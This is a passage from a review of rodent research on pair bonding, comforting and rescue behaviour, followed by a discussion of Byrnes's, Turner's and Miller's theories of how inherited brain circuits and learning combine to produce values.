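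These results are also a reason not to infer what is innate from a single molecule, since a species can inherit a behaviour that doesn't depend on any one gene. Berendzen and Manoli argue that bonding in prairie voles is "canalised", meaning that it tends to develop the same way despite genetic or environmental disturbances. If so, the mutants' bonds are evidence that the capacity to bond is deeply inherited, because it survives the loss of what looked like its most important part.

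### A capacity that is inherited and a partner who is not

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose each vole's partner. They caged two voles that had never met, and a few hours or days later each preferred the other to a stranger. If a vole had been caged with the stranger instead, the stranger would have become its partner, so the vole must have learned who its partner was.

This meets the strict standard for learning that is hard to apply to sensitised rats and mouse fathers, because the change reflects the details of the vole's own experience. A hormone released during mating can trigger bonding, but it carries no information about which female is in the cage.

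Prairie voles are typically ready to learn this way, but montane voles are not, even when both live with a mate. Prairie voles appear to inherit something like a rule to treat an animal as more rewarding than others after spending enough time with it, especially if they have mated with it. Which animal that is depends on each vole's experience.

Forming a bond and keeping it also involve different processes. Nuccio and colleagues report that the stress hormone corticosterone prevents female voles from forming new bonds but does not affect bonds they already have. Similarly, LIT-001 helped animals form a preference but interfered with showing one. The brain must therefore store something that outlasts the chemical conditions that helped create it.

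A pair bond needs recognition as well as reward. Suppose that a male vole learns the value of contact with other voles by the same rule as the virgin mouse in the earlier example with pups. After three contacts with female A, he expects 0.875 from her and still 0 from female B, so he goes to A. But if he cannot tell them apart, whatever he learns about A applies equally to B, and he would seek company without preferring A. A fault in either recognition or reward could produce the same failure in the test.

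### Recording how a partner gains value

Long and colleagues recorded accumbens activity over several days to find when a partner becomes special. They followed each animal from its first meeting with a partner through mating, separation, reunion and an encounter with a stranger.

In both sexes, sniffing the partner's face or body produced more activity at the reunion than it had at their first meeting. This happened in mutants as well as normal voles, so the change does not need the oxytocin receptor. In normal males, contact with the partner also produced more activity than contact with a stranger. The five mutant males that preferred their partner showed the same difference, but the three that preferred the stranger showed very little difference.

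Among the mutant males, the more a male's accumbens response to his partner exceeded his response to the stranger, the more time he spent with his partner (a correlation of 0.91) and the less with the stranger (−0.96). Among normal males, the corresponding correlations were weak (0.19 and 0.10), although they all preferred their partners. So the difference in accumbens activity can't be the only thing that keeps a normal male with his mate. It can't fully explain the preference in normal females either, because after six hours they already preferred their partner while their accumbens responded about equally during contact with either male.

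Mutant males that spent more of their contact time sniffing a female's hindquarters in the first half hour after meeting her tended to prefer her five days later, while those that spent more of it side by side with her tended to prefer the stranger. Voles identify each other by sniffing, so perhaps the males in the second group enjoyed the contact but didn't learn enough about the female to recognise her. This comparison included only about six males, so it is only suggestive until someone repeats it with a larger group.

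Greater activity with a partner might reflect familiarity rather than value, since the partner is also the animal the vole knows best. Researchers could separate the two by adding a third choice, such as a sibling the vole has lived with for just as long. The activity should be greater for the mate than for the sibling if it reflects value, and about equal for both if it reflects familiarity.

At first, a prairie vole probably finds touch, warmth and mating rewarding with almost any suitable companion, and experience then attaches that reward to one of them. But the partner preference test shows only that a vole wants to be near its mate, and it might want that for its own comfort. Experimenters have had to test separately whether it also responds to its mate's distress, by distressing one of the animals.

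## Helping distressed adults: comfort, rescue and who receives it

Mice often groom a cagemate that has just been through something frightening. Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and their colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested whether this comforting depends on the same neurons as caring for pups. They report in their 2026 *Nature* paper, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Brain's Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*, that mice that spent more time caring for pups also groomed stressed adults more. Neither general sociability nor self-directed behaviour explained the link, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*. This makes it less likely that some mice simply lick everything, including themselves.

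### Silencing the neurons for one behaviour during the other

A correlation between two behaviours can't show that they share neurons, so the team labelled MPOA cells according to when they were active and later silenced them. Liu and colleagues used a similar method to study isolation and reunion neurons.

The UCLA team first marked MPOA neurons that were active while mice were with pups. When they silenced these neurons, the mice groomed stressed adults less. They then marked neurons that were active while mice comforted an adult. When they silenced those neurons, the mice groomed pups less.

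The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly, and an overlap suggests a common system only if it is larger than chance would produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of MPOA neurons respond to pups and 20 per cent to stressed adults. If the two responses were unrelated, a fifth of the pup neurons would still respond to stressed adults. The silencing experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the marked cells matter for both behaviours. But they silenced every marked cell, including those active in only one behaviour, so they cannot show that the shared cells alone were responsible.

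The shared neurons might also control only grooming, rather than care as a whole. Mice groom both pups and stressed adults, and Kohl and colleagues had found that some MPOA neurons are active specifically during grooming. If the team had silenced neurons that make a mouse lick any other animal, both kinds of grooming would have fallen.

Caring for pups and comforting stressed adults seem to have more in common than licking. Raising or lowering activity in the fibres from the MPOA to the VTA changed both behaviours, and both were accompanied by dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. Stimulating galanin fibres along this route also made virgin mice work harder to reach pups, so the route probably affects motivation as well as licking. A good further test would be whether mice with silenced pup neurons still climb a barrier to reach a stressed adult.

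Hong and his colleagues suggest that comforting between adults evolved on top of older circuits for parenting. The two behaviours share neurons, which fits that history but can't show which came first. It is still more plausible that parenting did, because no mammal can reproduce without caring for its young, whereas many could manage without comforting adults.

### Pulling an unconscious companion's tongue

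Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* describes how three research groups reported in 2025 that mice try to rouse unconscious companions. Live Science's *Mice administer 'first-aid' to friends* covers experiments by Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and their colleagues at the University of Southern California, in which mice spent an average of 47 per cent of a 13-minute test interacting with an unconscious partner. They first sniffed and licked the partner, then bit at its mouth and tongue. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in more than half of cases they pulled the tongue out of the partner's mouth. When the team put a harmless object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, tongue-pulling removed it 80 per cent of the time.

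The treatment does seem to help. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* that anaesthetised mice got back on their feet sooner if a bystander was with them. To find out why, they pinched other anaesthetised mice on the tongue, a hind paw or the back, and only pinching the tongue shortened recovery. They traced a pathway from the tongue to an arousal region, the locus coeruleus, and blocking it eliminated the bystander's effect.

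The third group, again at UCLA, found that grooming around the face and mouth speeds recovery. In *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, Sun, Wu and Hong report that the medial amygdala distinguishes unresponsive companions from responsive ones and drives the grooming. In the stimulation experiments, activating cells in the same region made mice groom pups.

It is much less clear that the mice are trying to revive anyone. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, points out that the unconscious mice in the Southern California experiments lay on their backs, which mice rarely do. Dead mice, also on their backs, drew the same response. Mice that were supposed to be asleep lay on their fronts and received little attention, although they too had apparently been drugged. An exposed, open mouth might be enough to trigger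 ordinary grooming, in which a mouse licks another's face and removes debris. Arakawa adds that if we infer a wish to rescue from tongue-pulling, we should also infer an intent to murder when mice eat their young.

Cao and colleagues' results weaken this objection but don't remove it. Their bystanders pulled the tongues of anaesthetised mice but not dead ones, and worked their jaw muscles harder than when grooming a face. If the dead and anaesthetised mice lay in the same position, posture can't be the whole explanation. However, the two laboratories disagree about how bystanders treat dead mice. A simpler test would be to give every recipient the same anaesthetic and lay half of them on their backs and half on their fronts.

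### Companions in pain, and consolation in voles

Pain in a known location allows a more exact test, because researchers can see whether helpers attend to the spot that hurts. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected mice with melittin, the main pain-causing substance in bee venom, in the back of the neck, where they could not lick themselves. Their cagemates groomed them and spent about 28 per cent of the grooming time licking the injection site. When the team added a local anaesthetic to the injection, the cagemates groomed them less and licked the site less, so they were responding to signs of pain and not just to a fresh wound.

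This care depended on neurons in the central amygdala that carry the vasopressin receptor V1a, a receptor that also matters for pair bonds in male voles. Killing the neurons reduced care of injured cagemates but left general sociability unchanged. Switching them on with light made mice groom both injured and uninjured cagemates, but they licked the back of the neck only if the cagemate was in pain. Evidently the light triggered the urge to groom and the cagemate's condition determined where the mouse licked.

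Geng and colleagues also switched on these amygdala neurons when a mouse was alone, and it made licking movements at nothing. By this test, the neurons directly drive licking. The same test could show whether MPOA neurons drive an action or maintain a caring state. The amygdala neurons probably do more than drive licking, because they were also more active when a mouse first investigated an injured cagemate than when it investigated a healthy one. Like the MPOA neurons, they send fibres to the VTA.

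Among rodents, researchers first studied this kind of comfort in detail in prairie voles. James Burkett, Larry Young and their colleagues reported in 2016 that voles groom a cagemate more if it has recently been stressed. Summarising the findings in *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026) write that the grooming depends on oxytocin and lowers the recipient's anxiety and stress hormones. Voles also come to match a stressed partner's fear, anxiety and physiology, according to *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress*.

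The chemistry is different in mice. Geng and colleagues found that mice unable to make oxytocin groomed and licked injured cagemates normally, but mice without the V1a receptor did so less. Oxytocin may still matter when the companion is unconscious. *An oxytocin-gated circuit from the hypothalamus silences olfactory tubercle neurons*, a 2026 preprint, links it to grooming of anaesthetised mice. Comforting probably doesn't depend on a single molecule, even within one species.

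### Contact, curiosity or relief

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues introduced a test that made helping easier to count. One rat is shut in a clear tube, and a free rat can let it out by opening a door. Most free rats learn to do it. The freed rat then joins its rescuer, so the rescuer may want company more than it wants to help. *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes* mentions this objection, and rodents do work for company after time alone.

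Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, addressed the objection that rats free others only to get close to them. They put a perforated divider across the arena, so that when the door opened, the trapped rat could escape only into the far side. The free rats had 12 daily sessions and counted as openers if they released the other rat in at least a third of them. Five of eight rats became openers for a trapped cagemate, and none of eight did for an empty tube. The two rats were further apart after the door opened than before, so opening it was a poor way to get close.

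In a larger group, 31 of 56 rats (55 per cent) became openers, compared with about 70 per cent in the original test, which allowed contact. Contact may therefore be only part of the motive, although these figures come from different experiments.

The empty tube controls for curiosity about doors and tubes, but not for curiosity about an odd, wriggling, squeaking object. Experiments on mice, such as those in *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool*, give the sceptics more support. In tests with unconscious companions, Cao and colleagues used a toy mouse as a control. Bystanders stayed near the real mouse and ignored the toy, but curiosity could still explain this, because a real mouse that doesn't move is stranger than a toy.

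The helper's own distress is the hardest motive to rule out, and the pain experiments suggest it is part of the explanation. Mice groomed injured cagemates less when Geng and colleagues gave them a drug that blocks an early step in the stress response. Mice that could see and smell an injured cagemate through a divider but not touch it had more stress hormone in their blood than mice that could groom it. The more a mouse groomed, the lower the hormone was in both animals half an hour later. Apparently, seeing a companion in pain distresses a mouse, and caring for the companion relieves that distress.

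A mouse that wanted only to end its own distress could also move away from the source. But when Geng and colleagues let mice choose between an injured cagemate and a healthy one, the mice spent more time with the injured one. Lee and colleagues likewise found that group-housed mice spent more time with a stressed stranger than with a calm one. Mice therefore seem to be drawn towards a distressed animal, which is close to what many people mean by sympathy. A stricter test would offer the mouse a comfortable place where it could no longer see, hear or smell its companion. The review *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* recommends saying that rodents show emotional contagion (catching another's emotion) and leaving open whether they have empathy.

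Another approach is to make helping unpleasant. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, put pups on the far side of a pool, which mice dislike entering. They tested ten mothers and ten virgins that had lived with the mothers since before the births. Unexpectedly, with 20 millimetres of water in the pool, the virgins did better than the mothers, although they were clumsier and dropped pups more often. On the raised maze that RIKEN researchers used, by contrast, the mothers were the ones that took the risk. The mothers in the pool experiment avoided deep water even when there were no pups beyond it, so they may have cared as much as the virgins but disliked the water more.

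In a later version the pups were inside tubes with paper lids. None of the females that opened the tubes left the pups there, which suggests they weren't just interested in the tubes. However, the females had already practised retrieving pups across the pool, and this evidence concerns pups, not adults. The effort an animal makes also shows how strong its motive is but not what the motive is, since a mouse might cross water to stop a noise it can't bear.

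The same caution applies to reward. UCLA Health describes the release of dopamine during comforting as a sign that helping is intrinsically rewarding. But when Ruzal and colleagues used chemogenetics to inhibit the nucleus accumbens, rats kept freeing trapped companions, and five of eight learned to do so with the region inhibited in several of the early sessions. Inhibition did reduce friendly contact after the release in this part of the experiment, which used the original arena, where the rats could meet. The results don't contradict each other, because grooming a mouse and opening a door for a rat are different acts, but dopamine in the accumbens may reflect pleasure in company more than pleasure in having helped.

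### Growing up alone

Lee and colleagues tested whether mice need a normal youth to comfort others. They restrained a mouse in a narrow tube for half an hour, put it in another mouse's home cage and timed how long the second mouse groomed it. They also gave mice a choice between a stressed stranger and a calm one, each under a wire cup, to see whether the mice could tell them apart. All the mice had stayed with their mothers until weaning at 21 days.

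| Housing after weaning | Spends longer with the stressed stranger | Grooms a stressed mouse more than a calm one |
|---|---|---|
| With other mice throughout | Yes | Yes |
| Alone until adulthood | No | No |
| Alone for two weeks, then tested | No | No |
| Alone for two weeks, then two months in company | No | No |
| Alone for two weeks as an adult | Yes | No |

Mice isolated only as adults could tell which stranger was stressed but did not comfort a stressed mouse. Noticing distress and acting on it are therefore separate abilities, and company in the first two weeks after weaning seems to matter especially for noticing it.

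Isolated mice sometimes froze in front of the cups, which group-housed mice never did, but this kind of fear of other mice can't explain their lasting lack of comforting. After two months of company, the freezing stopped but the lack of comforting remained. The team tested only eight or nine of these rehoused mice, though, and could have missed a partial recovery. Every mouse also met the calm partner a day before the stressed one, so familiarity with the test might have contributed to the extra grooming. Familiarity alone can't explain it, since isolated mice followed the same schedule and showed no increase.

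Lee and colleagues suggest that young mice learn to read and respond to one another's emotions through play, which would be learning in this report's sense. But isolation also deprives mice of touch and warmth, and it might disturb brain development regardless of what they would have learned from companions. Rearing some mice with companions that never play, or that never show distress, would help separate these possibilities.

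### Passing on a grooming

A single good experience can make a mouse more helpful. In *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, Sun, Hong and Wu (2026) restrained a male mouse, then let him spend an hour with a partner that either could groom him or was behind a wire mesh. A day or two later, they put him with a different cagemate that they had just stressed. Males whose partners had been able to groom them groomed the stressed cagemate more, but they groomed calm companions no more than before.

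Males groomed the original helper and another cagemate about equally, so the change was not a way of repaying a particular helper. Among males tested with the original helper, those that had received more grooming later groomed more, but the amount of sniffing or huddling they had received made no clear difference. The effect seems to depend on touch, because a drug that dulled skin sensation during the first meeting reduced the later grooming.

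Females showed no such change, perhaps because their partners had groomed them much less in the first place. The people scoring the videos knew which group each mouse was in, so the size of the effect needs an independent check.

Giving comfort, by contrast, did not make males give more of it later. Those that had already groomed a stressed partner comforted the next one no more than males kept behind a mesh did. Yuhan Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that comforting is largely innate. One practice session is a short test of that, but even males that had received no grooming groomed stressed companions more than calm ones. Being groomed seems to strengthen an existing response, much as female rats licked often in infancy later lick their own pups more.

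### Whom a rat will free

Familiarity affects who gets help, but not consistently. Prairie voles groom stressed partners more than stressed strangers, and *Paraventricular thalamic nucleus plays a critical role in consolation and anxious behaviors* reports the same preference in mice after a companion had surgery. But Lee and colleagues found that mice groomed stressed strangers as much as stressed cagemates. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, males pulled the tongues of unconscious strangers and cagemates equally readily, while females did so less for strangers.

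The clearest evidence that upbringing determines who gets help comes from rats. In 2014 Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues reported that rats would free a stranger of their own strain trapped in a tube, but usually not one of an unfamiliar strain. After living with one rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. The team also fostered rats from birth with a mother and litter of another strain. As adults, these rats freed strangers of the strain they had grown up with but not rats of their own strain.

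A rat evidently learns whom to help from the animals around it, not from an inherited picture of its own kind or from its own smell, which a fostered rat has with it all its life. It extends what it has learned to unfamiliar animals of the same type, which a vole doesn't do with what it learns about its mate.

The experiment with the divider complicates this account. Ruzal and colleagues' rats had not lived with the other strain, yet they freed unfamiliar rats from it about as often as cagemates. Four of eight became openers for the unfamiliar strain and five of eight for a cagemate, and the larger group showed no difference either. Groups of eight could have been too small to reveal a moderate bias, and rats helping the unfamiliar strain were less consistent from day to day, but the agreement between the two groups is still hard to dismiss.

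If the result holds, a rat that leaves an unfamiliar animal trapped may respond to its distress but be unwilling to share a space with it afterwards. Ruzal and colleagues suggest that the divider removes a threat. They could test this by running the arena with and without the divider in the same experiment, and measuring stress hormones in the free rat before the door opens. They also cite earlier work in which adolescent rats freed rats of unfamiliar strains even without a divider, so the reluctance seems to develop with age.

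Care of pups follows a similar pattern in male mice, many of which are caring as juveniles and hostile as adults. Comforting adults shares some MPOA neurons and a route to dopamine with parenting, and it may develop in the same way, with young animals ready to help many others until wariness makes them more selective. If so, experience would determine which animals a rat helps largely by teaching it which ones are safe to be near. This learning left the fostered rats unwilling to free even rats of their own strain.

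## Theories of how fixed and learned parts combine

The fostered rats learned whom to free based on the animals they grew up with, but they apparently did not have to be taught that a trapped companion was worth freeing. Voles similarly inherit a readiness to bond but have to learn who their mate is. The experiments do not show how the inherited and learned parts connect. A circuit in the hypothalamus is in place before a vole meets its mate, so something must link that circuit to what the vole later learns about its mate. The most detailed proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem.

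### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in 2026) sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. A region learns from scratch if its output is no more useful to the animal than chance before the animal has had any experience. Other things that start this way are an artificial neural network with random connection strengths and an empty memory stick. Byrnes groups the regions that learn from scratch into the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum, amygdala and striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens). Together these fill more than 90 per cent of the human brain. The Steering Subsystem, which does not learn from scratch, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

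In this theory, genes supply the Learning Subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age, but not what it learns. The Steering Subsystem works from birth. It sends rewards and other teaching signals to the Learning Subsystem, and it can also act alone. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

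Each subsystem processes visual input separately. An essay sympathetic to the theory, in the magazine Asterisk, describes the superior colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Genes can connect such a detector to an escape circuit because its cells develop in a predictable place. Genes can't do this in the visual cortex, because experience determines which neurons there come to respond to a hawk.

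Much of the rodent evidence fits this division. Virgin mice have a usable pathway for care in the MPOA, while their auditory cortex adjusts to the rhythm of the calls they hear. The amygdala fits less well. Destroying the medial amygdala leads male rats that would otherwise kill pups to care for them. If the region had learned nothing about pups, it should have had nothing useful to pass on, so losing it should have made no difference. The rats might have learned about pups from their siblings in infancy. Alternatively, part of the amygdala may belong on the same side of the division as the hypothalamus, and Byrnes allows for small exceptions.

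### How a fixed circuit can respond to a new concept

Suppose a scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires and feels ashamed. Asterisk uses a similar example to illustrate a puzzle in the theory. If the shame comes partly from her hypothalamus, something must have triggered it, but the hypothalamus has no inherited representation of a colleague or a scientist. She learned those concepts, and no gene could have determined in advance which of her neurons would store them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. It is the problem of how the symbols in a thinking system come to be connected to things in the world.

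Byrnes's solution is a set of cells he calls Thought Assessors, or short-term predictors, most of them in the striatum and amygdala. Each learns to predict one particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. The simplest rule that would do this is a standard one in machine learning:

change in a connection = learning rate × (actual signal − predicted signal) × activity of the input

In a person's fear of spiders, for example, a brainstem detector responds to something skittering and raises the heart rate. The predictor for that reaction then strengthens its connections from whichever cortical cells are active, such as those that represent the spider's shape. Later, just hearing that there is a spider behind them can set off the person's reaction. Genes need to specify only the crude detector and where the predictor's output goes, not which cells will represent spiders.

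The predictor could easily learn the wrong thing, since the person may have been daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the detector also pulls attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while attention is on it. The person then learns to fear spiders, cobwebs and perhaps a corner of the cellar, but not the singer.

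### The gosling and the boot

Goslings follow whatever conspicuous object they saw about 13 to 16 hours after hatching. This is normally their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes uses this behaviour, called imprinting, to show how his model could work:

1. The gosling's optic tectum, the bird equivalent of the superior colliculus, has a crude inherited detector for mother-like objects.
2. Whenever the detector responds during those three hours, it sends a teaching signal to one predictor that receives visual information.
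3. The predictor strengthens its connections from the cells that are active, and so comes to respond to the look of this particular goose, or boot.
4. After the three hours, the learning rate drops to zero and the predictor stays as it is.
5. The predictor's output travels along an inherited connection to the Steering Subsystem, which rewards the gosling for staying close to whatever matches.

Byrnes offers this as an exercise and admits he has not studied imprinting closely. One objection is that three hours is too short for a gosling to learn its mother's voice and smell. Another is that the cells representing her may change as the rest of the brain keeps learning, so a frozen predictor would gradually stop recognising her. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and doubts there is a simple fix, because once the teaching signal stops, nothing independent remains to check the predictor against.

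The rats that freed trapped companions are only partly like goslings. What they learned in infancy affected whom they freed as adults, but new company could still change this. Another of Byrnes's sketches, about young children's fear of strangers, fits the rats better. In it, an inherited detector signals that an adult is close, and the child's default reaction is fear. But if the predictors signal safety, the Steering Subsystem follows them instead. The predictors learn to signal safety for a particular person after enough time has passed without harm.

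Virgin rats might become used to pups in the same way. If so, sensitisation would involve both learning and release, because learning that pups are safe would free the rat's existing motive to care. On this account, sensitised rats should remain wary of other unfamiliar animals.

### A circuit for compassion

Byrnes posted his account of compassion in 2024 and published a preprint of it in 2026. The circuit for compassion has to respond to someone else's feelings, which the Steering Subsystem cannot sense directly.

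In the proposal, inherited detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person turn on a signal in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes guesses that this signal comes from one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. The signal briefly draws attention away from the observer's own body, so cortical cells that normally represent the observer's feelings can reflect what the other person seems to feel. The predictors respond to those cells as usual, but because the signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the result as information about somebody else. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", which lasts a fraction of a second and takes no deliberate effort.

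The predictors must not learn during that moment. Otherwise, people who watched strangers being punched, without feeling pain themselves, would gradually lose the reaction.

The last step turns the other person's apparent feeling into a reward or a punishment. Roughly:

reward = friend or enemy × importance × the other person's apparent feeling

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friend counts as +1, an enemy as −1, the importance of the meeting as 0.5, and the other person's pain as −1. Multiplying these values gives a reward of −0.5 for seeing a friend in pain, which is unpleasant, and +0.5 for seeing an enemy in pain. The same circuit would therefore produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes doubts that multiplication fully describes how these factors combine, since a highly aroused person can feel overwhelmed whatever the other person feels.

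In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that someone who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant can get relief by helping or by looking away. He thinks people often help because they want approval and because anxiety keeps their attention on the problem. In mice, stress hormones fell when they groomed an injured cagemate, as the theory would predict, but the mice also chose to spend time near the injured mouse when they could have avoided it. They probably weren't seeking approval, so either the injured mouse caught their attention or something else about an injured companion attracts them.

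Byrnes thinks rats may have a version of this circuit, but he also gives a simpler explanation for why they help. A contented rat might squeak in a particular way, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding. He found no evidence that rats make an effort to harm rats they dislike, so they may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could shock a mouse in a striped chamber, then let it watch from somewhere safe as a cagemate that had never been shocked walked in. If mice use their own feelings to predict those of others, the watching mouse should react before the cagemate shows any distress, and more strongly than when it sees the chamber empty. If mice respond only to squeaks and other signs of distress, the cagemate's entry should make no difference. Byrnes says the specific circuits for social instincts are the most speculative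 part of his theory.

### Turner's argument that genes cannot find learned concepts

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the symbol grounding problem severely limits which values genes can build in. To hardcode a fear of death, the genome would have to specify a circuit that responds when a person thinks about death. But each person learns the concept of death, and it won't form in the same neurons in everyone. Turner concludes that genes can't directly make people fear death, care about family or want to punish cheats.

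Turner argues that even if concepts form in roughly predictable places in the brain, a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person is unlikely to be what makes anyone care about others. People who are blind from birth use their visual cortex for other things, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere unusual, where such a circuit would miss it. They still care about other people.

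Turner's argument still allows genes a large role. He accepts that they could connect a detector for cute faces to the reward system, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places. He considers his conclusion probable rather than certain. He first put the chance that genes reach several of the more interesting concepts below 4 per cent, then raised it to 8 and lowered it to 3. He made the last change partly in response to Lehrman's warning that calling a behaviour innate can stop people investigating how it develops.

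Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into shard theory, which holds that human values are collections of learned decision-making habits, or "shards", each of which becomes active in the situations where it once led to reward. On this theory, a virgin mouse might first find contact with a pup rewarding, then learn two tendencies, one to go towards squeaks and another to check the corner where pups tend to stray. Her caring about pups would consist of these tendencies together, and no gene would have specified any of them.

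Much of shard theory's neuroscience comes from Byrnes, but he disagrees with the theory's description of the inherited reward circuitry as "crude". He estimates that fully describing that circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

### Could a few examples be enough?

One reply to Turner is that genes could specify a concept without encoding its location in the brain. Suppose the genome stored a compressed version of ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had learned about the world, it could find the neurons that responded most strongly to all ten and connect them to an inherited reaction. The pictures wouldn't have to define a tree exactly. A similar method might identify death as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to act.

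Turner agrees that this is possible in principle but thinks it is unlikely to have evolved. Most of the clues to death are also learned concepts, so genes would first have to encode a way to locate those. People who share Turner's view add that children often have to be told that death is not a long sleep. People might also fear death only because it would prevent everything else they want, and that fear would not need its own circuit.

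Another reply is that the cortex's concept of a dangerous stranger may be tied to the older fear circuit from the moment the concept forms, because the cortex learns partly by predicting the body's state, and hunger, fear and arousal had control circuits long before mammals had a large cortex. This proposal resembles Byrnes's account of predictors. Turner thinks such links form to some extent but has asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract ideas.

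Both sides accept that an inherited detector can train a learned response, as in imprinting. They disagree mainly about how abstract a concept genes can influence in this way. Rodent studies can't settle this, because nobody has shown that mice think about death or fairness.

### Miller's case from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected later in 2022 that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He argued that genes build an animal and the variants that work better spread, so genes never need to search an adult brain for a concept. Miller said that Turner's reasoning, if sound, would also show that evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina.

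This comparison is incomplete because a retina develops in a predictable place, so genes can connect it to other cells, whereas experience determines where a concept forms. Natural selection can favour animals that avoid death or look after their families, but Turner asks what kind of brain development selection can use to produce such animals.

Miller's other argument is based on heritability, the share of the variation between individuals in a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 human traits, which found an average heritability of 0.49, and notes that political and religious values are heritable too. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller thinks shard theory implies that it should fall with age, because experience has had longer to act on an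 adult. A 2019 analysis of animal behaviour, including parenting, found an average heritability of 0.24.

But a learned value can be heritable. Suppose that contact with a pup is worth 1 to mice of one strain and 0.2 to mice of another, and that both learn by the rule in the earlier example. After three contacts, the first strain expects 0.875 and the second 0.175. Every mouse had to learn what to expect, but the difference between the strains is entirely inherited. Byrnes similarly explains the rise in heritability with age by suggesting that people with similar innate rewards gradually settle into similar lives. Pope had always expected genes to account for about half of the variation in values.

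Heritability therefore doesn't refute shard theory, but the breeding experiments are evidence against the idea that the inherited part is crude. Some of the genetic differences between deer mice and oldfield mice affect only nest building, which would be surprising if mice inherited one simple reward for being near pups.

### Which rodent cues genes could specify

Genes could plausibly specify the cues that matter most to an inexperienced mouse. The vomeronasal organ detects chemicals using receptors that genes encode, and its signals follow a regular route to the hypothalamus. This may be why a virgin male can attack a pup without learning anything about pups first. Touch signals also reach the brain along predictable nerves. A cloth tunnel partly satisfied isolated mice, much as a gosling will follow a boot. This suggests that the mice's inherited detector for company is also crude.

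Females' response to pup calls may combine inherited and learned parts. Virgin females already prefer the most common call rhythm, and experience then extends that preference to other rhythms.

Stored examples might help an animal recognise pups, which are similar in every generation, but they would not help a vole recognise its particular mate. In Byrnes's terms, mating and contact would produce a teaching signal, and a predictor would learn to associate that signal with the smell of the vole that was present. Recordings from voles are compatible with this. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes counts as part of the Learning Subsystem, rose when voles sniffed their partner after bonding. Nobody has yet identified the teaching signal or shown that these cells predict it.

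### A steering system that changes

Asterisk describes the Steering Subsystem as "relatively static", which is hard to reconcile with the MPOA, where galanin neurons lose many of their inputs in a young mouse and gain new ones during pregnancy.

Byrnes replies that change in the brain isn't necessarily learning from scratch. A computer program can keep a count without learning in any interesting sense, and he thinks the hypothalamus contains many such adjustable values. Male mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because a connection there grows stronger, and its strength is in effect a record of their wins. Rats that have repeatedly run short of salt develop a greater appetite for it. In each case, experience adjusts one or a few settings, whereas a region that learns from scratch could end up in a vast number of states.

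This reply works well for changes that follow age or hormones, but less well for some others.

| Change | Trigger | Does the reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Galanin neurons lose inputs at two weeks | Age | Yes |
| Galanin neurons gain inputs and fire differently in pregnancy | Hormones | Yes |
| Males stop attacking pups | Mating and living with a female | Probably, since one setting could be enough |
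| Pathways for aversion weaken in virgin rats | Days with pups | Only if the rats become less fearful in general |
| Preoptic neurons respond to a sister but not to a strange female | Reunion after time alone | Not by itself |

The last finding, from the work on social isolation, fits the theory least well. Those neurons respond differently to a sister, which may require information that the mouse has learned. That information might reach them from the Learning Subsystem, as Byrnes would expect, or they might have stored it themselves. Alternatively, sisters may touch each other more than strangers do, in which case the neurons needn't recognise anyone.

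The theory could become impossible to test if its supporters can call any change in the hypothalamus a setting. Researchers could avoid this by blocking changes in synapses only in the hypothalamus while a vole gets to know its mate. The vole might bond more slowly, but if Byrnes is right, it should still learn to tell its mate from a stranger. If it couldn't, the hypothalamus would be doing more than his theory allows.

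### What the variety of cells suggests

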